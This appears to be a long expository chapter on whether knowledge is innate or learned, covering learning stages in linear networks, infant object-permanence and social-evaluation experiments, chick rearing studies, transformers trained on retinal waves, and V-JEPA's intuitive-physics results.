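At time 1.90, when the middle mode is half learned, the strongest is almost complete and the weakest has reached only 4%. Someone testing the network would see three separate advances, even though the weakest mode has been growing all along, doubling about every 0.35 time units. Its first six doublings take it only from 0.001 to 0.064, which would hardly show in the network's answers. Networks that learn modular addition make similar hidden progress before they generalise.

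Smaller starting weights make the change look more sudden. If $a_0$ is a thousand times smaller, the weakest mode takes 6.91 to reach the halfway point, twice as long as before, but its rise from 10% to 90% still takes 2.20. Saxe and colleagues proved that the wait can become arbitrarily long compared with the rise.

With only one layer, the equation is $\tau\, da/dt = s-a$. Every mode reaches the halfway point at about the same time, so no stages appear. The stages therefore depend on depth and on small starting weights, which the designer chooses. But nobody has to specify the stages or decide when each begins.

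### Broad distinctions before fine ones

The strength of a mode depends on how many items and properties it involves. In the four-item example, each item has three properties, shares two with the other member of its kingdom, and shares one with each member of the other kingdom. The square of the animal–plant mode's strength is proportional to $3+2-1-1=3$, while for the canary–salmon mode it is $3-2=1$. The network therefore learns to separate animals from plants before it separates birds from fish. It would learn to tell a robin from a canary later still, because they share nearly all their properties. Saxe and colleagues proved that the same order arises in larger datasets where properties change at random down a family tree.

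Learning in this order temporarily produces false beliefs. At first, the network predicts flying with a strength of 0.25 for all four items, since one in four flies. Once it has learned the animal–plant mode, its prediction for the salmon rises to 0.5, because half of the animals fly. That prediction falls to zero only when the network learns to tell the canary from the salmon. Saxe and colleagues compare this with children who believe that worms have bones, a belief they can't have learned from seeing worms. Learning general patterns first explains such mistakes, whereas steadily accumulating separate facts would not.

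Infants also often form broad categories before narrow ones. *The development of categorisation and conceptual thinking in early childhood* describes an experiment in which two-month-olds formed a category of mammals that excluded furniture, but not a category of cats that excluded dogs. *Biological Motion Primes the Animate/Inanimate Distinction in Infancy* describes another in which 18-month-olds touched toys in an order that separated animals from vehicles but not dogs from horses. They could make the finer distinctions by 30 months.

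Other evidence complicates the picture. *The Categorization of Objects With Uniform Texture at Superordinate and Living/Non-living Levels* cites a finding that children over three tend to learn words such as "car" before broader ones such as "vehicle" or narrower ones such as "Beetle". Brain scans in *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex* (O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) showed both broad and specific categories in two-month-olds.

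Saxe and colleagues reply that naming tests involve older children and that some words are more common. They also show that the middle level can have the strongest modes if its categories have sharply opposed properties. The theory is therefore compatible with either order, so broad-first learning in infants is good evidence for the theory only if the things infants see have the statistical structure it requires.

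The network also avoids a circularity rather like the one in Spelke's argument about objects. To know which things are birds, a learner seems to need to know which features matter, but to know which features matter, it seems to need to know which things are birds. The network learns both together, because each mode contains both. In a large, noisy dataset, this works when

$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)} \cdot \frac{K_oK_f}{\sqrt{N_oN_f}} > 1.$$

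Here $K_o$ of the $N_o$ items form a category that shares $K_f$ of the $N_f$ features. Members have those features with probability $p$, and all other features occur with probability $q$. Suppose there are 1,000 items and 1,600 features, with $p=1$ and $q=0.5$. The network can find a category of 40 items that share 40 features, but not one of 30 items that share 30.

This answers the claim that a learner must have a category before it can find examples of it. But it doesn't solve Spelke's problem of how an infant comes to separate each item from everything else, because the network receives the items already separated.

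### Stages in other kinds of network

The result would matter less if it held only for linear networks, since practical networks are not linear. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, found similar stages in convolutional networks, simple attention networks and networks of ReLU units, which output zero for any negative sum. Their explanation involves saddles, which are settings of the weights where the error is locally flat but can still be reduced by moving in some direction. Training slows near a saddle and speeds up once the weights move away from it. The best solution for a small network often corresponds to a saddle in a larger one. A large network can therefore behave first as if it had one working unit (a neuron, filter or attention head), then as if it had two, and so on.

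In linear networks, the delays arise because some patterns in the data are stronger than others. In simple attention networks, random differences between the starting weights also matter, because the attention head that starts out strongest grows much faster than the rest. Making all the patterns equally strong removes the intermediate plateaus from a linear network but only shortens them in an attention network. A sudden gain may therefore reflect chance differences in the starting weights rather than anything special about the skill.

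Not all networks learn in stages. Zhang and colleagues found that large random starting weights generally prevent stages, and that networks using tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, probably don't have them in general. Their analysis of the learning process covers only two-layer networks, although their simulations produced stages in many deeper ones. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, proved that deep ReLU networks leave their first saddle in a similarly simple way, but their proof covers only the start of training.

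Language models also learn simple patterns first. *Position* (2026) cites evidence that early in training they learn which word tends to follow which. But it cautions that networks may just be learning frequent patterns first, and that the frequent patterns in nature, or in the data people collect, may happen to be simple. If so, the order of learning depends on the data as well as the network.

### Combining facts into new conclusions

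So far, the network has only learned to reproduce its training data. Reasoning also requires it to reach conclusions it wasn't taught. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (Rydel, 2026) extends the mathematics of linear networks to cover such conclusions.

Rydel's model gives every entity a position in a 16-dimensional space and every relation a displacement. A street map is a two-dimensional analogue. Suppose $x$ means "one block east", $y$ means "one block north", and $z$ means "one block diagonally north-east". To learn that $b$ is one block east of $a$, the model adjusts its numbers until $p_a + r_x \approx p_b$, where $p$ is a position and $r$ a displacement. In this world, $r_x + r_y = r_z$, but the model has to learn that from individual facts. The idea that relations are displacements that can be added is built in, and it is a large part of what makes combining them possible.

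Whether the model can discover the law depends on which facts it receives. Suppose that they include

$$p_a + r_x = p_b, \qquad p_b + r_y = p_c, \qquad p_a + r_z = p_c.$$

Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third cancels all the positions and leaves $r_x + r_y = r_z$, so every solution that fits the facts must obey the law. If the last fact is instead about two places, $d$ and $e$, that appear in no other fact, the model can fit it with any displacement $r_z$ by moving $e$ to match. The facts then leave the law undetermined, and more training on them cannot help. Rydel proved that, in general, the facts determine a law exactly when one can derive it by adding and subtracting multiples of the training constraints.

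The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument assumes that a child's data leave grammar undetermined in the same sense. We can't use Rydel's criterion to test that assumption, because the criterion applies only to additive laws and grammar is not one.

Even when the facts determine a law, the model needs time to learn it. In the one-layer version, the error in a law is

$$\delta(t) = \sum_k c_k\, e^{-\lambda_k t/\tau},$$

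where each $\lambda_k$ measures how strongly the facts constrain one combination of positions and displacements, and $c_k$ is that combination's contribution to the initial error. Laws that depend on weakly constrained combinations emerge later. Across 16 laws in 200 artificial worlds, the median time for a law to emerge ranged from 4,000 to 21,438 passes through the data with one layer, but only from 1,125 to 1,400 with three. Rydel predicted these times from the data and the starting weights, with a median error of zero at the resolution of the tests. The size of the range is not typical, since Rydel had chosen the worlds to spread the times out.

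Each component of the error shrinks smoothly in the one-layer version, but an answer counts as correct only once the right entity is the nearest candidate. Some of the suddenness therefore comes from the choice of metric.

### How one fact can unlock many

A single new fact can settle many questions if it removes the only remaining ambiguity. Rydel trained models on two grids of nine entities each, using the same relations in both but no facts connecting them. The models learned the shape of both grids, but the second grid could be anywhere relative to the first. One connecting fact fixes its position and so determines the answers to 80 other questions about pairs of entities in different grids.

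| Layers | Correct before the link (of 80) | Correct 30,000 passes after it | Correct without it | Median passes to reach 72 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 77.8 | 0.7 | 24,082 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 79.9 | 0.0 | 3,771 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 80.0 | 0.0 | 2,250 |

The controls, which continued training from the same weights without the link, show that the new fact caused the improvement. But the models needed thousands of passes to infer its consequences, and every pass included the old facts as well as the new one. Rydel cites experiments in which people made many such inferences after seeing limited linking information. The theory is better at explaining which conclusions one fact makes possible than how people reach them so fast.

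Rydel also supplied part of the solution in the test. Each question gave the number of steps to take along each relation, so the model did not have to find the route itself. In 468 of the 600 linked runs, integration also caused the model to get at least one of its original facts wrong, though it later recovered in all but one of these runs.

### From the order of learning to particular skills

In the equation for a mode, learned strength always ends at $s$, the strength of the pattern in the data. The theory therefore predicts when a network will learn the patterns it is given, but gives no reason to expect those patterns to include planning or understanding other minds. Saxe and colleagues write that the phenomena their linear network can capture "still barely scratch the surface of semantic cognition". They say that abilities such as theory of mind, causal reasoning and keeping track of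 who did what to whom need more complex processing.

The order of learning does not guarantee that a network will settle on the most reusable solution. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks*, trained networks to describe objects that had both shared features, such as colour, and a unique tag. A single network never relied only on the shared features at any point in training. When each new network learned briefly from the previous one's output, the descriptions became more systematic over the generations, but the networks still used the tags. They stop depending on the tags only in the limit of very many objects.

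Rydel's experiments also used linear models, artificial worlds and laws that were additive by construction, and he leaves open whether the results extend to nonlinear networks or messier kinds of knowledge. The mathematics removes one argument for innate stages in children, because an abrupt improvement is not by itself evidence that a new component has matured. Whether the things children ordinarily see and hear contain strong enough patterns for a particular skill is a separate question.

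## What infants and newborn animals can do, and machines given the same experience

The earlier a skill appears, the less time there was to learn it. Nativists therefore look for skills in very young infants, while empiricists argue either that the infants had enough experience or that the test measured something else. Much of this argument has been about object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight.

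The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget concluded that infants lack object permanence until about nine months. Younger infants who watch someone cover a toy with a cloth don't try to lift the cloth, although they can grasp both cloths and toys. But searching for the toy means doing one thing in order to do another, and infants start combining actions in this way at about the same age. Younger infants might know where the toy is but be unable to plan how to get it.

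### Looking longer at impossible events

Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, avoided this problem with a test that required only looking. Infants first watched a wooden screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until they habituated, meaning that their looking time fell by at least half. The experimenters then put a yellow box behind the screen, which hid the box as it rose. In the possible event, the screen stopped when it reached the box, after 120 degrees. In the impossible event, it swung all the way over, apparently through the box, and then swung back to reveal the box still standing there. (A one-way mirror let the experimenters switch to an identical screen with no box behind it.)

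Psychologists call this method violation of expectation. It compares how long infants look at an event that should surprise them with how long they look at one that shouldn't. The impossible event repeated the movement that the infants were already bored with, and the possible event showed a new one, so infants who had forgotten about the box should have looked longer at the possible event. The 21 infants looked longer at the impossible one. Another 22 infants saw the same two movements with the box to one side, out of the screen's path, and showed no overall preference.

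Baillargeon (1987), in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, ran similar experiments with younger infants. This time an assistant secretly lowered the box on a platform, and the control groups saw the screen move with no box at all. The infants looked for these average times, in seconds:

| Infants | Behind the screen | Full rotation | Shorter rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4½ months | Box | 29.2 | 17.7 |
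| 4½ months | Nothing | 15.1 | 16.2 |
| 3½–4 months, fast to habituate | Box | 23.8 | 14.7 |
| 3½–4 months, slow to habituate | Box | 23.5 | 27.7 |
| 3½ months, fast to habituate | Toy | 22.0 | 14.2 |
| 3½ months, slow to habituate | Toy | 23.2 | 26.4 |

The result for the older infants is clear. The younger ones showed no preference as a group, and the difference appeared only when Baillargeon separated those who had habituated quickly from those who hadn't. Dividing a sample after seeing the results can easily produce false patterns, so it matters that the same division produced the same result in a new group, the one with the toy. But the groups were small, with nine fast habituators in the first and twelve in the second.

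Spelke favours the core-knowledge reading, in which infants are born with a conception of objects as bounded bodies that exist continuously and move along continuous paths. Baillargeon also described an alternative in which infants are born with a mechanism that can learn about permanence from a few observations. For example, infants wave their arms from early on and could notice their hands passing in front of and behind objects. The experiments can't distinguish these explanations, but they count against theories such as Piaget's, in which object permanence depends on skills that infants lack in the first three months.

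Three months is still enough time to learn something. Newborns fail to see a partly hidden object as a single thing, while four-month-olds succeed. In the experiments that Spelke reviewed, the results for two-month-olds were unclear. This pattern suggests gradual learning, but at least part of the improvement was in seeing motion rather than understanding objects, because two-month-olds also succeeded when experimenters made the object's movement easier to detect.

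### Other reasons for a long look

Infants often look longer at new things, but they sometimes prefer familiar things that they haven't finished taking in. In the screen experiment, the impossible event contains the familiar movement. An infant who still preferred the familiar would look longer at the impossible event even without noticing that it was impossible.

Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, tested this explanation by varying which event infants saw first. Some of the 36 infants habituated to a full rotation with no block, some to a rotation that stopped at a block, and some to an impossible rotation that seemed to pass through one. Every infant then saw all three events, plus a short rotation with no block. If infants look longer at the impossible event because it is impossible, they should do so whichever event they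 saw first. The researchers concluded instead that preferences for novelty and familiarity determined looking times.

The familiarity explanation doesn't easily account for some of Baillargeon's results. The control infants had seen just as much of the full rotation, and they didn't prefer it. The explanation could still hold if the box made the scene more complicated, so that infants in the main experiment needed longer to take it in. But then the infants who were slow to habituate should have had the strongest preference for the familiar movement, since they had presumably taken in the least, and they showed no preference for it.

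More generally, looking time may not separate surprise from ordinary interest. In Dunn and Bremner's *Investigating looking and social looking measures*, some six-month-olds saw one object turn into another, which should be impossible, while others just saw something new. Both groups looked longer than before by similar amounts. The infants who saw the impossible change also looked at other people more often than they had at the end of habituation, so looking at others might be a better sign of surprise.

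Researchers have also measured pupil size, since pupils widen when people are surprised. *Pupillometric VoE paradigm* found evidence that 18-month-olds keep hidden objects in mind, but none for 10-month-olds. That is only weak evidence that the younger infants can't do it, because most infants start reaching for hidden objects between eight and ten months. The pupil test may just be less sensitive.

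Spelke's review also cites experiments in which infants between three and six months old reached for objects in the dark. Baillargeon and colleagues had objected to earlier evidence of this kind because an infant who reaches in the dark may only be finishing a movement that began with the lights on. But the reaching tests and the looking tests have different weaknesses, so their agreement makes it fairly likely that infants keep track of hidden objects by about four months. It is weaker evidence that infants have anything like an adult's concept of an object.

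### A famous result that failed to replicate

Some claims about early competence concern social judgement as well as objects. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a puppet play in which a character tries to climb a hill, a helper pushes it up and a hinderer pushes it down. When the experimenters offered the infants the helper and the hinderer, 26 of 28 infants aged six or ten months reached for the helper. Many people took this as evidence that humans start judging others' behaviour before anyone can teach them to.

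ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that repeats important infant studies, published its version as *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025). Researchers at 37 laboratories on five continents agreed on one procedure and registered their plan in advance. They tested 1,018 infants between 5.5 and 10.5 months old and included 567 in the analysis. When the characters pushed a climber, 49.34% of infants preferred the helper, which is no better than chance. When the characters pushed an inanimate object instead, 55.85% preferred the one that pushed it up, which was also not reliably different from chance.

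With a sample of this size, the margin of error for the helper condition is about five or six percentage points, which rules out a preference anywhere near the original 93%. A small preference, or one that develops later, is still possible. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* did find a preference in slightly older infants. It used a different play, in which a character needs help with a ball, and measured looking instead of reaching. It suggests looking may be the more sensitive measure, because each infant reaches only once. That may be right, but measuring looking brings back the problem of telling a social judgement from a visual preference.

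The failure to replicate does not bear directly on object permanence, which is supported by evidence from several methods. But the original experiments on hidden objects also used small groups, with only 12 infants in each condition of Baillargeon's study of four-and-a-half-month-olds. A single striking result of this kind is not enough to show that a concept is innate.

### Categories in the two-month-old brain

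Brain imaging avoids some of these problems, because researchers don't need to interpret a look or a reach. O'Doherty and colleagues, who found that two-month-olds have both broad and specific visual categories, scanned 130 awake infants of about that age and got usable data from 101. The infants looked at 36 pictures, three from each of 12 categories, including cats, crabs, trees and shopping carts.

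The researchers calculated how similar the patterns of brain activity were for each of the 630 possible pairs of the 36 pictures. This list of similarities describes how a brain region groups the pictures, and researchers can compare it with the corresponding list for adults or for an artificial network. In the ventral visual cortex, which adults use to recognise things, the correlation between infants' and adults' lists was 0.58 at two months and 0.65 at nine months.

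To test whether the infants' brains were only grouping the pictures by simple visual features, O'Doherty and colleagues statistically removed the effects of size, elongation, colour and compactness. The categories remained. The correlation between the brain responses and a division into animate and inanimate things was 0.20 at two months, 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults. The rubber duck fell among the animals at every age, so the brain region seems to respond to what animals typically look like, and the result doesn't show that two-month-olds know what is alive.

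The comparison with artificial networks is more relevant to learning. A network trained to recognise objects matched the infants' brain activity better than the same network with random weights, so the infants' brains respond to features that a network can learn from images. A network trained without labels matched the brain activity about as well as one trained with labels. But this doesn't prove that the infants learned those features. Evolution could have produced them, because they are useful for telling things apart.

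O'Doherty and colleagues leave open whether the infants learned their categories within two months or were born able to distinguish them. They doubt that experience explains everything, since young infants see blurred images with little colour. On the other hand, one published estimate is that a baby sees a new object every ten seconds for ten hours a day. At that rate, a two-month-old would have seen about

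$$60 \times 10 \times 360 = 216{,}000$$

objects, counting repeats. Even if very young babies sleep too much to reach this figure, two months isn't obviously too short for learning. Scans at birth would help to settle the question, though they would still miss anything learned in the womb.

But the lateral occipitotemporal cortex, which helps adults perceive shape, showed no sign of the categories at two months or at nine. Rhodri Cusack, who worked on the study, told The Transmitter (*Infant visual system categorizes common objects by 2 months of age*) that this region might develop later because it needs connections to movement. If so, infants may need to handle objects, not just watch them, before it matures.

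### Whether helpless infants are pre-training

Chickens and horses walk on the day they are born, but human infants need about a year. The usual explanation is that human babies are born with immature brains because they have to be born before their heads grow too big for the birth canal. Cusack, Ranzato and Charvet (2024) dispute this in *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model*. They compared the timing of 271 events in brain development across 18 mammals and found that human birth comes relatively late in the sequence. Brain scans also show that many networks are already working in newborns.

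According to one theory, infants are helpless because they are learning something more general than any particular skill. This would resemble the way engineers "pre-train" large networks on unlabelled data, then adapt the resulting "foundation model" to particular tasks with much less data. Infants can't do much supervised learning before they know any words, or learn much from rewards for large movements before they can make any, but they can look, listen and find patterns. On this theory, the patterns aren't yet connected to actions, so an infant can learn a great deal while showing little of it in its behaviour.

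Part of the evidence comes from simulated robots. A network trained by reward to walk usually has to start again to learn to run, whereas one that has first learned by watching can adapt to both. The theory also predicts that new brain systems, such as the frontal lobes, should become involved after the helpless period. Cusack and colleagues acknowledge that macaques are a difficulty for the theory, because their helpless period is shorter than that of humans, yet their visual representations seem quite similar.

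Zettersten, Foushee and Goddu (2025), in *'Helpless' infants are active, goal-directed agents*, replied that infants never go through a purely passive stage. Within weeks, they learn from rewards and cry to get particular responses. By three months, their experience of acting on objects changes what they expect other people to do. Infants who walk early also tend to talk early. Zettersten and colleagues argue that if a longer period of passive learning were useful, infants who start moving early should be at a disadvantage later.

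That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because children who develop quickly may do so in several areas at once. The evidence for early action counts more strongly against the claim that learning happens in two separate stages. But infants could learn a general model of the world from data that they partly choose themselves, so the core of Cusack and colleagues' idea could still be right. Their idea also leaves open what infants start with, since a brain that works well at birth already has a lot of structure before pre-training on the visible world begins.

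Even poor eyesight might be useful for learning. Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, trained networks on unlabelled videos that imitated how infants' vision develops. The videos went from grey to coloured and from blurred to sharp, and kept their frames in order. The networks recognised objects more robustly. A version that combined these features also beat standard training on depth perception, including when the training videos came from cameras worn by infants. As with Elman's fading memory, the designers supplied a schedule but no knowledge of objects. If infants benefit in the same way, their genes help them learn by controlling when their eyesight improves.

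### Raising chicks with a single object

Chicks are convenient for controlled rearing because they can walk and feed themselves almost immediately and don't need a parent. The psychologist Justin Wood raises them in chambers where two opposite walls are screens. The chicks hatch in darkness, and for their first week in the chamber the only object they see is a virtual one rotating on a screen.

Chicks imprint: they become attached to something they see soon after hatching and try to stay near it. Researchers can therefore test what a chick recognises without training or rewarding it. In the chick's second week, two screens show different objects while cameras record which one it stays closer to. In Wood's first experiment of this kind, published in 2013, chicks that had seen an object from a limited range of angles recognised it from new ones. Turning an object can change its image a great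 deal, so the chicks must have learned more than the particular images they had seen.

This ability could be inborn and need only an object to look at. Wood and Samantha Wood tested this by changing how the object moved. Chicks raised with a slowly rotating object recognised it from new viewpoints, while those raised with a faster one recognised it only from familiar viewpoints. In other experiments, chicks that saw an object jump between views were much worse at recognising it than chicks that saw its appearance change smoothly.

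The chicks' surroundings affected what they knew, so their knowledge counts as learned by Spelke's standard. Chicks learn to recognise an object from new angles in about a week, from a single example. They must also start with a bias towards treating images close together in time as related, because otherwise they would not depend so much on smooth movement. That bias is general and includes no particular object.

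### Chicks and hidden objects

Evidence from chicks on hidden objects supports the opposite conclusion. Spelke cites a 1995 experiment by Lucia Regolin, Giorgio Vallortigara and Mario Zanforlin in which newborn chicks passed a test of object permanence that human infants fail at several months old. Through a small window, the chicks could see an object they had imprinted on, but to reach it they had to turn away and walk around a barrier. Once the object was out of sight, they still turned towards the side where it was.

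These chicks had at least some ordinary visual experience. For *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024), a team that included both Wood and Spelke raised chicks in a virtual world where nothing ever passed behind anything else, and the chicks still passed tests of object permanence. The team raised other chicks in a world where objects teleported from one hiding place to another while out of view. These chicks saw thousands of such events and no normal disappearances, yet they searched as if hidden objects stay where they are.

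It is hard to see how the second group could have learned this from what they saw, since all their evidence was against it. Nativists predicted this result for animals raised in different surroundings. The result is also a problem for the idea that chicks learn everything with one flexible system that fits whatever data it receives, because such a system should have learned to expect teleportation.

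The experiments don't show exactly what the chicks start with. It might be a general concept of an object or a much narrower rule, such as "go to where you last saw your mother", since either would lead a chick to search in the right place. The experiments also don't show that human infants start with the same thing, because natural selection is more likely to favor early knowledge in an animal that walks on its first day. But they do disprove the claim that no animal could have such knowledge without learning it from objects. Chicks thus seem to learn one skill that involves objects and to start life with another.

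### Networks in the chicks' chambers

Pandey and colleagues also compared different designs in the newborn-chick study described earlier. The networks did better with contrastive learning, which makes a network's descriptions of related images more alike and those of unrelated images less alike. They also did better with many images from the chamber and with a convolutional architecture. Convolution builds in some assumptions about images, so these results left open whether a more general architecture could learn from so little.

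The same group tested this in a 2023 experiment with vision transformers, which use attention between image patches, as TAPNext does, and have no built-in rule that nearby patches belong together. After training on images from a chamber with only one object, these networks also learned to recognise that object from new viewpoints, although many researchers had thought they needed far more data than animals do. The comparison with chicks is again inexact, because the readout was trained with labels and the networks couldn't choose where to go.

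Mistakes can be more informative than successes in such comparisons, because many different systems could learn to recognise an object, but fewer would fail under the same conditions as chicks. Later work by the group, including experiments with line drawings, found that transformers and chicks succeed and fail on similar tasks. The chicks' belief that hidden objects still exist would be an even better test. A network trained only on teleporting objects should learn to expect teleportation, unless something in its design prevents it. If a transformer did learn this, it would differ from chicks in the very knowledge that nativists think is innate in them.

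### Learning before the eyes open

Learning could begin before birth, so nativism may not be the only explanation for why an animal's visual system already has some organisation when it is born. Before birth, cells in the retina produce spontaneous bursts of activity that spread across it in waves, and animal experiments show that these waves influence how the visual system develops.

In *Transformers Self-Organize Like Newborn Visual Systems When Trained in Prenatal Worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) asked whether a general learner could acquire that organisation from the waves alone. They generated up to 160,000 images of retinal waves using a simulator with settings for chicks, based on recordings from real retinas. Their training method assumes 100 milliseconds per image, so the images represent less than four and a half hours of activity, although the networks went through them 100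 times. The training objective made a network's descriptions of images from the same 300 milliseconds more similar and those of images from different times less similar.

The researchers then froze the networks and looked for three features of newborn visual systems. The first was sensitivity to edges in the early layers. They showed the networks lines at ten angles, 10 degrees apart, and measured how similarly each layer responded to each pair. If a layer is sensitive to orientation, lines at similar angles should produce similar activity. They compared the results with an ideal pattern in which similarity halves with every step:

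$$s_{ij} = 0.5^{|i-j|}$$

Here $i$ and $j$ are the positions of the two lines in the sequence. The ideal similarity is 0.5 for lines 10 degrees apart and 0.125 for lines 30 degrees apart. No layer of the untrained networks followed this pattern, but the early layers did after training.

To test the second feature, sensitivity to shape in later layers, the researchers used 16 objects that combined four shapes with four colours. Untrained networks responded most similarly to objects of the same colour, and trained ones to objects of the same shape. The third feature concerned receptive fields, the parts of an image that influence a given unit. In animals, these get larger from one stage of visual processing to the next. They also grew clearly across the layers of the trained transformers, but barely grew in the untrained ones. All three features became stronger with more training images and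 appeared in networks of three sizes.

Pandey and colleagues also trained networks on the same images in a scrambled order. None of the three features developed, so they depended on the order of the images as well as their content. But this may be because the training objective only works if neighbouring images are related. In 2008, Mark Albert and colleagues used a different learning method that produced sensitivity to edges from still images of simulated waves. So not every learner needs smooth movement, although chicks also learn better with it.

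### From "could" to "does"

The retinal-wave experiment is good evidence against one argument for innate content. Nativists can no longer infer from edge and shape sensitivity at birth that genes must specify it connection by connection, because a general learner can acquire it from activity that occurs before birth. Pandey and colleagues go further, writing that if such learning is sufficient, genes need not be given a central role in organising the visual system.

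That doesn't follow, because genes help build the retina that produces the waves. In effect, the genome supplies training data, which natural selection can improve. The simulator has different settings for chicks, ferrets, mice, rabbits and turtles because their waves differ. A genome too compact to list the brain's connections could still specify a process by which the brain learns them. Whether to call the result learned or innate is a matter of definition, because it arises through learning, but from activity inside the animal rather than experience of the outside world.

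Besides the waves, the designers of the networks also supplied an architecture that divides images into patches and an objective that uses time as a clue to what belongs together. The chick experiments suggest that brains may have a similar learning rule. But a transformer updates its weights by gradient descent, and few neuroscientists think that neurons do exactly that.

Two systems can also develop the same features for different reasons. Edges are useful for describing almost any image, so a network might learn to detect them, while a brain might get some of its edge detection from chemical signals that guide growing cells. The match on three broad features can't rule this out. The match is also imperfect, because human development is less tidy than a steady progression from edges to shapes. The lateral region that O'Doherty and colleagues found to be so immature in infants is one of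 the areas usually associated with shape, although their experiment tested categories rather than shape alone, and other research has found some response to shape there at six months.

To find out what brains do, researchers have to change the brain's input. For example, they could alter the order or speed of an animal's retinal waves and check whether its visual system changes as the network predicts. If the animal developed normally despite scrambled waves, that would be strong evidence that it doesn't rely on this kind of learning.

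Learning edges and shapes still falls far short of learning object permanence, the expectation that an object continues to exist when it is out of sight. A network can group red and blue squares together without having that expectation, and retinal waves contain no solid objects that hide one another. Researchers have tested for the expectation in networks trained on video, using the violation-of-expectation method used with infants.

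## Learning about objects and physics from video

*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) applied the infants' test to V-JEPA, a network Meta had trained only to fill in missing parts of ordinary videos. V-JEPA scored almost perfectly on a simple version, and the researchers concluded that understanding everyday physics doesn't require built-in core knowledge. Within months, three of them helped publish a harder test, on which V-JEPA scored close to chance. Researchers have since disagreed about how much V-JEPA had learned and whether a better learner could get more from the video a child sees.

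### Predicting descriptions instead of pixels

Some earlier researchers gave machines a sense of physics by programming objects, positions and forces into a system much like a video-game engine, which meant building in core knowledge. Others trained networks to predict the next frame pixel by pixel, without any concept of an object. These networks have to predict even unpredictable details, such as the flickering of leaves, that don't affect where a ball will roll.

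V-JEPA instead predicts a learned description of the missing video. During training, the software hides large blocks of a short clip. An encoder $f$ turns the visible part into a long list of numbers, its representation of the clip. A predictor $p$ uses that list to guess the representation of the hidden part. A second encoder $g$ looks at the hidden part and supplies the correct answer. Training reduces the difference between the two,

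$$\lVert p(f(V_{\text{visible}})) - g(V_{\text{hidden}}) \rVert_1,$$

where the bars mean the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists. The network could cheat by giving every clip the same description, which would make prediction trivial. To discourage this, gradient descent doesn't adjust the weights of $g$ directly. They follow the weights of $f$ as a slow-moving average. The encoder is free to drop details that nothing in the clip predicts, and nobody tells it that the details worth keeping include objects.

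To measure surprise, Garrido and colleagues froze the trained network and moved a short window, usually 16 frames long, along each test video. The network saw the first $C$ frames of the window and predicted the representation of the next $M$. Its surprise at time $t$ was the prediction error:

$$S_t = \lVert p(f(V_{t:t+C})) - g(V_{t:t+C+M}) \rVert_1.$$

The researchers showed the network pairs of videos that were identical except that something impossible happened in one, such as a ball rolling behind a screen and never coming out. They averaged the network's surprise over each whole video and counted a pair as correct if the average was higher for the impossible one, so guessing would score 50%.

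The differences in surprise were tiny. In one set of videos about vanishing objects, average surprise was 0.560 for possible events and about 0.008 higher for impossible ones. Ordinary variation between videos was twice as large, with a standard deviation of 0.016. Pairing the videos makes the effect visible because the two videos in each pair differ only in whether the event is possible.

### What V-JEPA learned

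V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, which uses simple computer-generated scenes. It scored 66% on GRASP, which tests more kinds of violations of physics, and 62% on InfLevel, which uses films of real objects. A similar network that predicted pixels scored only slightly better than untrained networks, as did two language models that take video as input.

To find out which principles V-JEPA had learned, the team trained a somewhat smaller version five times and compared it with 20 untrained networks. These are the differences that were statistically significant:

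| Principle | Test | Trained (%) | Untrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects don't vanish | IntPhys | 85.7 | 51.4 |
| Objects don't vanish | GRASP | 70.7 | 54.1 |
| Objects don't vanish | InfLevel | 72.1 | 52.5 |
| Objects don't teleport | IntPhys | 86.3 | 51.2 |
| Objects don't teleport | GRASP | 65.0 | 55.0 |
| Objects keep their shape | IntPhys | 83.7 | 51.7 |
| Unsupported objects fall | GRASP | 98.1 | 58.4 |
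| Dropped objects fall | GRASP | 74.9 | 55.3 |
| Objects don't change course by themselves | GRASP | 62.0 | 54.3 |

Training made no significant difference to V-JEPA's performance on GRASP's tests of colour constancy, collisions and solidity (the principle that one object can't pass through another), or on InfLevel's tests of gravity and solidity. But those two InfLevel tests require remembering an earlier event, and V-JEPA handles only three or four seconds of video at a time.

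In Baillargeon's experiment, infants of four and a half months looked longer when a screen seemed to swing through a solid box. V-JEPA seems to have learned that objects persist, but its result for solidity on GRASP suggests that it has not reliably learned that they block each other. Garrido and colleagues suggest that contact between objects may be too rare in the training videos, or that a learner may have to handle objects to understand it.

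The choice of training videos had a large effect. Clips of people making particular hand movements left the network near chance, while long how-to videos worked best. A network trained on only 128 hours of the how-to videos still scored over 70% on every IntPhys principle. A baby sees about that much in two weeks of waking life, but the training repeated each hour about 2,000 times, for the equivalent of 30 years of video.

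The exact form of the training task mattered less. Hiding random patches instead of large blocks lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points on IntPhys, compared with about 20 on recognising actions. The designers therefore supplied a general architecture and objective, with no concept of an object in either. The readout also helped. For most tests, they chose the number of frames the network saw before predicting that gave the best score on each principle, an adjustment that infants don't get. With one setting for everything, V-JEPA's scores were lower but still above chance.

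The 98% is good evidence that a network can learn to expect objects to persist in simple scenes without having that expectation built in. Finding out whether this holds in more realistic scenes required another test.

### A harder test

Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) made 1,416 videos with realistic lighting, textures and shadows for *IntPhys 2*. The videos test understanding of four principles: objects persist, keep their form, move continuously and don't pass through each other. Objects stay hidden for longer than in most earlier tests, sometimes because the camera turns away and back.

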